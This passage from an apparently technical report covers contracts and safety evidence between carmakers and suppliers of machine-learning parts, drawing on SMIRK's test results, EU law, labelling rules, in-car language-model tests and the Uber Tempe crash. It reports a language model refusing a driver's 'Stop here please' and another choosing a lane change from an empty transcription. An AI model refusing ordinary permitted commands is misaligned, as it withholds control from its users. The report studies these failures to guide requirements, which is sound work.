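A supplier may keep the evidence it produces, such as its detailed failure analysis, and let the manufacturer's assessor read it at the supplier's offices. The agreement has to specify this arrangement, because a manufacturer that discovers the restriction a month before production has little power to change it.

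During development, the standard also requires the supplier to tell the manufacturer if it cannot meet a requirement, and requires each firm to tell the other about changes that could affect safety. Once the cars are on sale, a firm that learns of a safety-related event has to report it to the other firms affected.

Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2020), in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, propose keeping the standard's existing list of documents for learned components and extending individual documents to cover matters such as training data. A supplier must either provide each document or argue why it is unnecessary. This suits an interface agreement because both firms already use the list. But an agreement copied from an older project would still have no entry for training data or labels, so neither firm would have to provide anything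 about them. Radlak and colleagues also cite researchers who identified 1,470 hazards that could affect computer-vision programs. An agreement cannot list them all, but it can specify which firm has to consider them.

### What a learned part adds to the agreement

The manufacturer and the supplier have to use the same definitions when they describe the operational design domain. One firm might count any wet road as "rain", for example, while the other counts only rainfall above 5 millimetres an hour. The agreement should also specify which firm is responsible for detecting that the car has left the domain.

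*Access to test data.* The manufacturer needs the detector's results for each condition, and the number of pictures each result is based on, because it cannot judge from a total score how the detector performs on the roads where its vehicles will drive. It also needs the right to run the detector on pictures that the supplier has never seen, since good results on pictures used in training could be due to memorization.

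ISO/PAS 8800 already requires the supplier to report known weaknesses. The agreement can add a deadline and define a weakness, for example as any condition in which the miss rate is more than twice the average.

Retraining changes parameters throughout a model, whereas correcting a line of code usually leaves the rest of a program as it was. A retrained detector can therefore miss fewer objects overall but miss some that the old version found. For example, the old version might miss 100 of 10,000 test objects and the new one 90, including 60 that the old version found. If the car's radar is poor at detecting those 60, the car as a whole has become less safe. The supplier should therefore list the newly missed objects, and the manufacturer should be able to refuse an update or return to the previous version.

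Once the cars are on sale, the manufacturer usually controls the data they record, but the supplier is the firm that can correct the model. A car cannot report the pedestrians its detector missed, so the agreement has to define signs of a possible miss, such as the driver braking hard when the detector reports nothing ahead. It also has to specify how soon the manufacturer sends recordings of these events to the supplier. Privacy law may limit what the manufacturer can send, since the pictures show faces and number plates.

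### What SMIRK leaves to its buyer

A Swedish research project developed SMIRK, the pedestrian emergency brake mentioned earlier, for a driving simulator. Its developers published the code, requirements, data and test results, so anyone can examine it as a buyer would. They warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

SMIRK's radar reports an object when a collision is less than four seconds away. A trained detector then checks the camera picture for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second trained model, the anomaly detector, checks whether that part of the picture resembles the training data. If the anomaly detector finds no resemblance, SMIRK treats the detection as false and does not brake.

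The assurance case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* covers only the pedestrian recognition component, and it rests on assumptions that a buyer would have to check:

| Assumption | What it leaves to the buyer |
| --- | --- |
| The driver is watching and can brake if SMIRK misses somebody | A new hazard analysis if the car lets the driver look away |
| The radar reports every pedestrian on a collision course | Evidence about the radar, since the camera check starts only after its report |
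| Country road, clear day, at most 70 km/h, no other traffic | A way to switch SMIRK off everywhere else |
| At most one pedestrian, standing, walking or running | Protection for groups and for people sitting or lying on the road |
| Other systems deal with animals and other obstacles | Those systems |
| The requirements given to the component are correct | The hazard analysis of the whole car |

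Some of these assumptions affect the design in ways the buyer might not expect. Because the domain contains at most one object, SMIRK permanently ignores any object that the anomaly detector has rejected. On a busier road, SMIRK might reject a traffic cone and then also ignore a person standing beside it. SMIRK also switches off the anomaly detector within 10 metres, where it proved unreliable.

The speed limit shows how a buyer might assess a mismatch. At 70 km/h, a car covers 78 metres in four seconds, and the requirements on the detector extend to 80 metres. At 100 km/h it covers 111 metres, but the test pictures stop at 100 metres, and the component missed children in 24% of those taken beyond 80. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared can stop from 100 km/h in 48 metres, so detecting a child at 80 metres would still be early enough. On a wet road, at half that braking rate,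 the car would need 96 metres and would hit the child. A buyer might therefore accept the higher speed on dry roads only.

SMIRK can also meet its requirement when the car hits a pedestrian. In 25 simulated tests with pedestrians, it braked at the first possible moment every time, but the car still hit the pedestrian twice. In one of these tests, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 58 km/h. A detector supplier cannot remove that risk, so it stays with the manufacturer.

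### The road worker in SMIRK's test results

SMIRK's developers set aside some pictures for a final test, which a separate firm carried out. The pictures show three people: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male road worker. Within 80 metres, the anomaly detector reduced false detections from 330 to 23, and without it the component would have exceeded its limit for these. But it also rejected real pedestrians, which raised the number of misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. That is 3.2% of the pictures, well below the limit of 7%.

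Of the 2,762 misses that the anomaly detector added, 2,546 were pictures of the road worker. All the added misses occurred within 50 metres, where each person appears in about 30,000 pictures, so the component missed the road worker in 8% to 9% of his pictures at that range. It exceeded the limit for him alone. The training pictures showed a man in casual clothes, a man in business clothes and a woman in business casual clothes, so the anomaly detector probably treated the worker's clothing as unfamiliar.

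A requirement that averages over all pedestrians does not rule this out. Similarly, a detector could meet a requirement to detect "stop signs" in 95% of frames and still never find a faded one. SMIRK is also required to recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance, but that requirement is not quantified. The published list of known weaknesses includes partly visible people, distant children and the anomaly detector's unreliability at close range, but not road workers. SMIRK braked in all four simulated tests with the worker, but this is weak evidence, because a system that failed for one road worker in eleven would pass four such tests about 70% of the time.

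The test report also used a looser limit than the written requirement. The requirement is that the component miss a pedestrian at most once in 99% of sequences of five pictures, so no more than 1% of sequences may have more misses. The limit in the test report was 3%. The measured figure was 2.3%, which passes the test but breaks the requirement. The separate firm nevertheless concluded that the component met all its requirements.

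### European law on AI suppliers

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on the "provider" of a high-risk AI system, normally the firm that sells it under its own name. Article 25 determines who the provider is when several firms are involved. If a high-risk AI system is a safety component of a product and reaches the market with it under the manufacturer's name, the manufacturer is the provider, even if another firm trained the model. A firm also becomes the provider if it puts its name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk.

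Suppliers often hold information that the provider needs to comply but does not have. The article therefore requires the provider and any firm that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for the high-risk system to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs. The Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88*, mentions suppliers that train, retrain or test models.

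Article 25 exempts firms that publish components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose model. SMIRK's pedestrian detector and anomaly detector both use open-source software from other firms. A manufacturer that built on the same software could not use Article 25 to demand information from those firms.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, made these duties stricter but postponed them. When a new firm becomes the provider of a system, the original provider now has to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. It is exempt only if it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Failing to meet these duties, or to make the written agreement, can now lead to a fine. For a large firm, the maximum is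 €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For AI in products, the duties start only on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

They will not apply to every product even then:

| Product | Will Article 25 apply? | What the Commission has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cars and aircraft | No | Take the Act's technical requirements into account when it writes new rules for these products |
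| Machinery | No, since the 2026 amendments | Add AI requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028 |
| Medical devices | Yes, if the AI system is high-risk | Decide by 2 August 2027 where equally protective product law makes some duties unnecessary |

The Commission must consider the Act's technical requirements for cars and aircraft, on matters such as risk management, data and accuracy. The duty to make written agreements with suppliers is in Article 25, a different part of the Act, so future vehicle rules need not include it. The same is true of the requirements for machinery.

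A firm that sells similar image-recognition models to a carmaker and to a maker of X-ray machines could therefore have very different obligations to each. From August 2028, it would need a written agreement with the X-ray firm if the machine's AI is high-risk, unless the Commission has limited that duty. The carmaker would have to negotiate for the same information, relying on ISO 26262 and its own buying power. X-ray machines of a type already on the market by then will be exempt from the new rules until their design changes significantly. Retraining the model might count as such a change, which is another reason to agree in advance who may retrain it.

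Even where the Act applies, the roles it defines may not match how firms work together. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) points out that these chains are often far more complex and dynamic than those roles. For example, a manufacturer may buy a complete camera unit from a firm that licensed the model from a second firm, which hired a third to test it. The manufacturer usually has a contract only with the first firm.

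### Who pays when a part causes harm

Product liability law covers cars and aircraft. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The new rules cover products that reach the market after that date.

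An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, a summary of the directive, explains that the maker of a defective component is liable as well as the maker of the product. Courts also have to consider the foreseeable effects of other products used with it. If several firms are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, and the firms then divide the cost among themselves.

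A component maker has a defence if the defect came from the product's design or from the product manufacturer's instructions. The safety manual therefore matters legally. If the delivery van drifted out of its lane and injured somebody, the lane detector's supplier could cite the camera heights of 1.3 to 1.5 metres stated in the manual and argue that the van's design caused the defect. If the manual had not mentioned height, the van's maker could argue that the detector was defective because it came without a warning about the limit.

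A contract between the manufacturer and supplier cannot reduce what an injured person may claim, but it can affect how the two firms share the cost. The *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart* notes that a manufacturer may agree not to recover money from a very small or small firm that made a software component. A start-up may insist on this, since one serious accident could bankrupt it. The manufacturer then pays the full cost of the supplier's mistakes, so it has more reason to examine the supplier's evidence before buying.

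### Does confidentiality prevent enough exchange?

A supplier has good reasons to withhold evidence. Its training images may have cost more than the rest of the detector, and a carmaker could use them, or a detailed list of failures, to build a competing detector, or could pass them to a rival supplier. A written list of weaknesses could also help an injured person's lawyer. If every supplier withholds evidence for these reasons, the manufacturer receives little more than an overall score and a statement that the part met its requirements, and its assurance case lacks the evidence it needs about the part.

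Nobody will ever drive SMIRK, but its industrial partners were still very reluctant to have their names anywhere that might suggest liability. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* warns that legal discussions can stall such projects completely. The SMIRK project largely removed the record of which partner had contributed what, which a development interface agreement has to contain.

The law leaves the manufacturer and supplier to settle for themselves what stays secret. Article 25 protects trade secrets when a former provider has to help a new one, but that clause does not refer to the written agreement with suppliers.

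One solution is for an independent assessor to examine the supplier's data confidentially and report only the conclusions. This works when the manufacturer can state its questions precisely. It works less well if the assessor checks only the supplier's own requirements, because the supplier wrote them for an assumed product. For example, SMIRK's final test was independent of the developers, but it still ended with a general statement that the component met its requirements.

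Another option is for the supplier to share summaries instead of pictures. SMIRK's results for each person take up only a few lines, and the problem with the road worker can be seen in them without any pictures of him. But it can be seen only because he was the only man in the test, so the results for "male pedestrians" were his alone. In a larger set with hundreds of men, the same category would have hidden the problem. The manufacturer should choose the categories, because it knows who will be on the road in front of its cars.

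The manufacturer can also negotiate the right to run its own tests on the part. For a pedestrian detector, it sends pictures and receives the detector's outputs, while the supplier keeps the model and the training data. If SMIRK performed on real roads as it did in the simulator, 100 pictures of different road workers would produce eight or nine misses, enough to show a problem. This access is also the only practical way to measure how often two suppliers' detectors miss the same pedestrian, since neither supplier would give its results to a competitor.

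Together, these three methods seem to answer most of the objection for failures common enough to appear in tests. They do not help much with very rare failures, where the manufacturer has to judge whether the training data covered the situation at all. Even then, the manufacturer rarely needs to see the pictures. For example, SMIRK's training set contained two men and a woman, none of them in work clothes. A supplier could disclose that in one sentence without giving away anything valuable, and the manufacturer would then know to ask about road workers.

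## Bought-in data, labels and general-purpose models

Manufacturers buy some things that affect how a product behaves but are not parts in the usual sense. Examples are training pictures, their labels, and large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The provider of a large language model trains it for no particular product and may run it on its own computers. A manufacturer needs requirements for both the training data and the model, but it is hard to say what those requirements should contain.

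### Why firms struggle to specify data and labels

For *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023), Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the Swedish car industry between December 2021 and April 2022. The interviewees worked for three international carmakers, a supplier and a labelling company, in jobs ranging from AI engineer to compliance officer. A workshop of 25 people from industry, including five of the interviewees, then voted on which problems mattered most.

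Firms could specify the number of pictures or their brightness, but interviewees cared most about variation, which they had no agreed way to measure. One asked how to tell whether a dataset had enough variety of children, as well as enough children. The answer depends on where the car will drive. Another interviewee said engineers partly discover the operational design domain during development, adding a restriction for each unacceptable problem they find. A complete data specification is therefore hard to write at the start.

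For labels, "quality" could mean precise box edges, correct classes or the number of objects labelled in each picture. One interviewee said that box edges two pixels off were a smaller problem than giving the same type of object different classes in different pictures, which happened because hundreds of labellers had interpreted the instructions differently. At the workshop, consistency got the most votes of any labelling problem, with five of 31 (16%), and pixel precision got none. The ranking is weak evidence because there were few votes and several other problems got four each.

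Purchasing habits made this worse. One interviewee described the traditional method as sending a drawing to five suppliers and choosing the cheapest. Another said customers often set abstract requirements, such as never missing a single pedestrian, so the supplier had to work out achievable requirements for each component.

Heyn and colleagues recommend that firms:

- record why they selected each set of data, so that the safety argument can refer to it
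- agree on common measures of variation
- specify both the labels and the labelling process, and put consistency before pixel precision
- check whether better labels would improve the model more than additional pictures would
- develop the data specification in several rounds, in a partnership instead of a conventional purchase
- use more open-source tools in joint projects.

Developing a specification in rounds seems realistic, but the requirements then keep changing, and testers need a stable version to check against. Firms can number each version and record which one each batch of labels followed.

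### Has practice changed?

Later interviews suggest that it has, in part. *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 people at six companies and four research organisations in late 2024 and early 2025. It reports that carmakers and suppliers typically keep labelling instructions under version control and revise them after feedback. Labelling software supports this. According to *Annotation Instruction*, a help page from the Swedish labelling company Kognic, each revision contains the classes, their properties and a written guideline. A guideline might specify that the box around a car should leave out the side mirrors, an example from Kognic's *Annotation Instructions*.

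The instructions seem to have improved less. One interviewee still called the way they were defined mostly ad hoc, and another could not trace which version had caused which problem. It could be unclear whether a construction worker counted as a pedestrian, which is worrying because SMIRK's anomaly detector often rejected the road worker. Cost pressure had also led to fewer manual checks, in one case of 5% of the labels instead of 10%.

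*Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) lists 18 recurring types of labelling error, including information lost when labelling instructions pass from one firm to another. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 16 people in 2025 and found that written requirements often lagged behind new models and sensors.

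These later studies are not independent of each other or of the first. The two on labelling appear to use the same participants, and overlapping groups of researchers in Gothenburg carried out all four. None of the studies measured how common each practice is.

*A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (Peng, Saeeda and colleagues, 2025) proposes a template for labelling requirements in which each instruction has a trigger, a context, an action, a reason and a test. For instance, when the lower half of a pedestrian in a city is hidden, the labeller must draw a box around the whole estimated body, including the feet, because the software that predicts the pedestrian's path needs to know where they touch the ground. In the same worked example, wheelchair users count as riders, with an extra label because they move more slowly than people on scooters.

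The example requires labels for more than 99% of road users and a weekly check of 10% of the delivered pictures, or 100 from a batch of 1,000. If those 100 pictures showed 500 road users, as few as two missing labels would be too many to conclude with 95% confidence that the 99% requirement was met. Peng and colleagues have compared the template with the 18 error types on paper but have not yet tried it in a working labelling project.

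### How a labelling rule changes a model's score

Published labelling rules differ on whether to box a half-hidden pedestrian and how much of the person to include. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) has labellers estimate the full body. CAM2's *Image Labeling Guidelines*, mostly copied from an older public dataset, have them box only the visible area and skip objects that are less than 10–20% visible.

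Suppose a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians, of whom 800 are clearly visible and 200 are at least half hidden. *Occlusion for Free* (2026) reports a detector that misses 3% of visible pedestrians and 27% of largely hidden ones. At those rates, a detector would find 776 of the 800 and 146 of the 200. Suppose also that it draws a perfect box around the visible part of each person it finds.

A test usually counts a detection as correct only if the detector's box overlaps the labelled box enough. Under a common rule, the area the boxes share, divided by the total area they cover, must be above 0.5. If half of a person is hidden, a box around the visible half scores exactly 0.5 against a full-body label, so it counts as a miss.

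| Labelling rule | Labelled | Counted as found | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Box clearly visible people only | 800 | 776 | 97.0% |
| Box the visible part of everyone | 1,000 | 922 | 92.2% |
| Box the estimated full body of everyone | 1,000 | 776 | 77.6% |

The model and the pictures are the same in all three rows. The model would meet a requirement for 95% recall under the first rule and fail it under the other two, so the requirement is ambiguous until the manufacturer and supplier agree on the rule. The first rule also requires a decision about the 146 hidden people whom the detector found. They would count as false detections unless the labellers marked those areas for the test to ignore.

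The choice of rule should depend on how the product uses the box. Suppose the car estimates a pedestrian's distance from the bottom edge of the box, assuming that this is where the feet touch the road. The camera is 1.4 metres up, and a parked car hides the lowest 0.9 metres of someone 20 metres away. A box around only the visible part would give a distance of 56 metres. This car therefore needs the full-body rule, even though that rule gives the lowest score. A car that gets its distances from lidar might be able to use boxes around the visible part.

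Words such as "heavily occluded" are not precise enough on their own, because datasets define them differently. *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues, 2022) compared the definitions used by public datasets. A pedestrian who is half hidden is heavily occluded in one dataset, where that category covers 35–80% occlusion, but only moderately occluded in EuroCity Persons, where the strongest category starts at 80%. KITTI, another dataset, just uses the phrase "difficult to see". Labels can also be inconsistent within a single dataset. *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO* (2024) found that the outlines in COCO, a widely used collection of labelled pictures, sometimes include whatever is hiding part of an object and sometimes leave it out. The paper attributes this to inadequate instructions.

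Excluding difficult cases from a test can hide dangerous misses. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) lists published scores for ten detectors. One had an average miss rate of 11.0% on the usual test group, which contains people who are at least 65% visible, and 49.3% on less visible people. The usual group can leave out a pedestrian standing directly in front of the car.

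Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled four public datasets, increasing the number of labelled objects by 60% in KITTI and 40% in COCO. Part of the increase comes from a change of rule, since KITTI's original labellers had deliberately marked some areas "don't care". Many of the added objects are tiny. Among objects at least 40 pixels high whose class was fairly certain, the original KITTI labels lacked only 961, compared with 22,710 overall. The new labels changed the detectors' scores but mostly not their ranking. A carmaker can therefore be more confident using an incompletely labelled dataset to compare two suppliers' detectors than to set a pass mark.

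A usable requirement would state the labelling and scoring rules along with the performance target. It might specify 95% recall on pedestrians within 50 metres who are at least 20% visible, using full-body labels made under version 2.1 of the labelling instructions and requiring an overlap above 0.5 between prediction and label. When version 2.2 replaces those instructions, the supplier has to rescore the old model against the new labels to compare it fairly with a new model.

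### Upstream and downstream assurance

A manufacturer that uses a general-purpose model in its product usually has no influence over the model's training data or labels. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, distinguish two kinds of safety work. Upstream work covers questions about the model that do not depend on its use, such as whether it could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. Downstream work concerns a product in its setting, which for a vehicle includes the road layout, speed limits and weather.

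The model's provider does most of the upstream work and the product's maker does the downstream work, and neither can easily do the other's. If the product is a car, the provider does not know how the car will use the model's answers, and the carmaker cannot check the training data as it would for a detector made to order, because it does not know what the model learned from. The carmaker may also inherit behaviour that made sense to the provider but is dangerous in a car. For example, a provider may train a model to refuse doubtful requests, which would be dangerous if the model refused a request to stop the car.

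### Language models in vehicles

*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, June 2026), a paper from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, examines this problem. Voice control of a car's entertainment system is already well established, but researchers have also proposed using language models to turn a driver's words into steering and braking commands.

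ISO/PAS 8800 deals with value alignment, which it defines as agreement with human values and with what people intend the system to do. Feakins and colleagues find that it devotes only a few short sections to the subject. Its suggested methods are also hard for a carmaker to apply to somebody else's model:

- Adversarial testing, which looks for inputs that make the model misbehave, is possible from outside.
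- Testing for robustness is possible too, for a well-defined task.
- Ethical frameworks exist, but the project still has to decide what alignment means for its own function.
- Value specification in practice means written instructions to the model, which nobody can rely on in a safety-critical product until someone has tested them there.
- Reward modelling, which trains the model on judgements of its answers, takes large resources and usually falls to the provider.

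They criticise ISO 21448 for a different reason. The standard covers latency (the delay before a system responds), but the available solutions, such as faster computers, a different model and continuous monitoring, do not yet make language models fast enough for steering.

They tested this with Talk2Drive, an open-source system in which one model transcribes the driver's speech and a language model then selects a command for the vehicle. They spoke 30 requests to it, ten each for motorways, junctions and parking, and repeated this with four language models. The delays in the table include transcription, and the last column is calculated from the longest delay.

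| Language model | Average delay | Longest delay | Distance covered at 108 km/h |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 138 m |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 136 m |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 157 m |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | about 19 s | 105 s | 3.2 km |

When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with that request, while the other three models chose to stop. In another case, the transcription of "Slow down and move to the right lane" was empty, and Claude Opus 4.5 still chose to change to the left lane.

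The models gave the same result as Talk2Drive's simple keyword rule on 57% to 70% of requests. This does not measure their accuracy, because the rule can give odd results, such as a lane change for "Please speed up".

Feakins and colleagues present the test as proof that such failures can happen, not as a measure of how often. It can't show more than that, since even 30 responses within a time limit would show only that the system meets the limit about nine times in ten. They also call models that reason step by step entirely unsuitable for cars, but they tested only one such model in one set-up and abandoned a second because it was too slow. Providers have since released newer models, and a delay of a few seconds matters much less when a driver asks for a parking space near the exit.

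Their main proposal is a reusable outline of a safety argument. It starts from a claim about one function in a particular vehicle and divides the hazard of delayed steering into two causes, misalignment and latency. For misalignment, the carmaker has to justify its choice of model, its tests and its guardrails (restrictions placed around the model). For latency, it has to justify the computing hardware, the choice of model and continued testing. They mark several branches as incomplete, including the one for a safety monitor, because they found no adequate evidence for them.

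The refusal to stop shows why the branches may be hard to separate, since an alignment researcher might call it excessive caution and a brake engineer would call it a missing output. The choice of term hardly matters for the requirement, because the car has to stop in either case.

### What to require of a model that nobody can inspect

A manufacturer that cannot look inside a model can still set conditions on how it gets and uses the model. These conditions depend largely on whether the model runs on the provider's servers or the manufacturer can download it.

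| Condition | Model on the provider's servers | Downloaded model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed version | The provider must keep the tested version available | The manufacturer keeps its own copy |
| Notice of changes | The provider must give enough warning for a full retest | Needed mainly for newly discovered weaknesses |
| Limits on outputs | The manufacturer's own software can enforce them | The same |
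| Response time | The provider can promise one, but the network adds to it | Depends on the car's computer |
| Repeatable tests | The provider must allow large tests of the exact version | The manufacturer can run them at any time |

Test results for a model apply only to the version tested. If a provider withdraws each version after two years and the cars stay on the road for 15, the manufacturer would have to test and install seven replacements. The manufacturer should have withdrawal dates written into its own contract, because a provider can revise its public documentation and the European duty to make written agreements with AI suppliers will not cover cars. Using a downloaded model avoids forced replacement, but adapting it brings a different risk. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that further training on apparently harmless data can have unintended effects, so the manufacturer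 would have to repeat its safety tests after any such training.

Engineers can limit a model's outputs without help from its provider. An ordinary program can accept only commands from a short list, reject an empty transcription and check that the next lane is clear. It can also recognise "stop" without using the language model. The model can still wrongly choose a command on the list, such as "change to the left lane", but the list limits the possible errors to a set that engineers can analyse.

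A time limit works in a similar way. If no answer arrives within, say, two seconds, the car discards the request and tells the driver. A slow response is then inconvenient rather than dangerous, provided that the car can safely do nothing. A time limit does not help if the car needs the answer to avoid a collision.

*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes a growing practice of writing requirements for language-model systems as tests, with reference examples, scoring rules and pass marks. Developers keep these tests under version control and run them throughout the system's life. This suits a buyer, who can apply the same tests to every new version. As with the simulated drives, 3,000 varied requests that produce no dangerous command would support a limit of about one in 1,000. The requests have to resemble what drivers really say, and repeating 30 of them a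 hundred times each would not support the same limit.

### Can a general-purpose model have a safety requirement?

Arguably, a general-purpose model cannot have safety requirements. A safety requirement limits the risk from a hazard, and hazards arise from a product in use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) likewise ties safety cases, also called assurance cases, to deployment "in a given context". A model that can write poems, summarise contracts and choose driving commands has no such context. It also has no definite failure probability, because Pai's formula weights each error by how often that input occurs, and nobody knows those frequencies across all possible uses. *What's Your Context* (2025), by the same three researchers, had already warned that general-purpose AI can exceed the limits of established assurance methods, which depend on context.

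A milder version of the problem arises with parts developed out of context, and their suppliers handle it by assuming a use and publishing the assumptions. The provider of a general-purpose model could do the same for driving commands, but the resulting requirement would cover only that use, and the provider may have little reason to do the work.

The requirement belongs to the component built around the model. In a car, this would include the instructions to the model, the checks on its inputs and outputs, the time limit and what happens after a refusal. Because this component has a specified use, a manufacturer can require, for example, that it respond to every spoken request within two seconds, with a listed command or "not understood", and that it choose a wrong lane change at most once in 10,000 requests. The frequencies in the formula come from drivers' actual requests.

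The reply seems right about where the requirement belongs, but whether the manufacturer can meet it depends on how much the rest of the component can check. An ordinary program can establish that a lane is clear without understanding what the driver said. But if the model has to judge whether a road worker is waving the car on or telling it to stop, a checker has the same difficulty as a perception monitor, and the model's own answers have to meet the permitted failure rate. Testing could show that the model meets a limit of one error in 1,000. For a limit of one in 100 million, the car would again need another part that prevents a crash when the model is wrong, unless the provider disclosed far more about the model's training than seems likely.

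## When requirements on different parts conflict

A car can be unsafe even when every part meets its own requirements. In the timing example, the camera and the detector each stayed within their permitted delay, but together they were too slow for the planner. Other conflicts don't involve accumulated delays, and this section covers four kinds. The figures in the next few paragraphs are invented.

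### Four kinds of conflict

The operational design domains of two parts may not overlap. Suppose one firm's vehicle detector is meant for motorways at speeds above 60 km/h, and another firm's emergency brake works only up to 50 km/h. Each performs as promised, but there is no speed at which both work. Redundant parts instead have to cover the car's whole domain between them. An ordinary camera may need daylight or street lighting, and a thermal camera may need air much cooler than the human body, so neither is guaranteed to work on a hot, unlit night.

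Requirements can conflict when two controllers act on the same actuator. Suppose a car's cruise control sends a command fifty times a second to brake gently at 2 m/s², its emergency braking system sends one ten times a second to brake at 8 m/s², and the brakes follow the latest command. Each emergency command lasts at most a fiftieth of a second before a gentle one replaces it, so the average deceleration is at most 3.2 m/s². From 72 km/h, the car needs about 62 metres to stop instead of 25. Even a single controller can have contradictory requirements. *Engineering a Safer World*, a 2011 book by Nancy Leveson, gives the example of train doors that must stay shut unless the train is standing at a platform, but must also open anywhere in an emergency. The designers have to specify which requirement takes priority and under what conditions.

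Making a pedestrian detector miss fewer people may cause more false braking. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2021), in *Requirement Engineering Challenges for AI-intense Systems Development*, give "Unwanted emergency braking shall not occur" as a typical requirement for automatic emergency braking. Suppose the detector's supplier meets a strict limit on misses by making the detector report pedestrians more readily. To limit unwanted braking, the brake's supplier then makes the brake wait for half a second of steady detections. Both suppliers meet their requirements, but a car at 54 km/h now travels another 7.5 metres before it brakes. It needs a further 14 metres to stop, so it would hit a pedestrian who steps out 20 metres ahead.

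Finally, each firm may assume the other covers a gap. The camera's supplier might rely on the detector to recognise when a dirty windscreen has blurred the picture, while the detector's supplier relies on the camera to report the dirt. If nobody wrote either assumption down, no requirement mentions dirt and both parts pass all their tests.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

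The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with a lidar, eight radars, eleven cameras and its own driving software. Uber's system did all the driving on a mapped route, at up to 45 mph (72 km/h). An operator employed by Uber sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

Volvo had built its own collision warning and emergency braking into the car. Its system could avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians at up to 43 mph, slightly below Uber's top speed. It was active when a person drove the car but switched off automatically when Uber's system took over. The companies said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and because Volvo had not designed the brake module to choose between two sets of braking commands.

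Uber's software classified objects as vehicles, pedestrians, bicycles or "other". It predicted each object's path from its class and its earlier positions, but discarded the earlier positions whenever the class changed. It treated "other" objects as stationary. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had consistently tracked her as a pedestrian, which it never did in this case.

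| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car's |
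| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

At 1.5 seconds the software planned to steer around her, but by 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible. Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second and did not alert the operator. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres.

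After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking no longer could, so 0.2 seconds before impact the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about a second before impact and took the wheel with 0.02 seconds left. The car was travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h).

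The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, using 20 variations of the woman's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but when Thatcham Research, a British car-testing organisation, tried the same model on a test track, it also either avoided a dummy with a bicycle or slowed considerably.

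### Which requirements were missing

NTSB does not list missing requirements as such, but its findings and Uber's later changes translate into a list fairly directly.

| Missing requirement | What Uber changed by December 2018 |
| --- | --- |
| Keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes | The software keeps them |
| Allow for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk | The software treats this as a possible goal |
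| Brake without delay in an emergency | Uber removed the one-second delay |
| Brake hard even if that can only soften the impact | The software does so |
| Decide which of two braking commands to obey | Uber and Volvo agreed on priorities, and Volvo's system stays on |
| Keep the two firms' radars from interfering | Uber's radars use a different frequency |
| Make sure that the operator watches the road | Two operators, and a camera that detects when the driver looks away |

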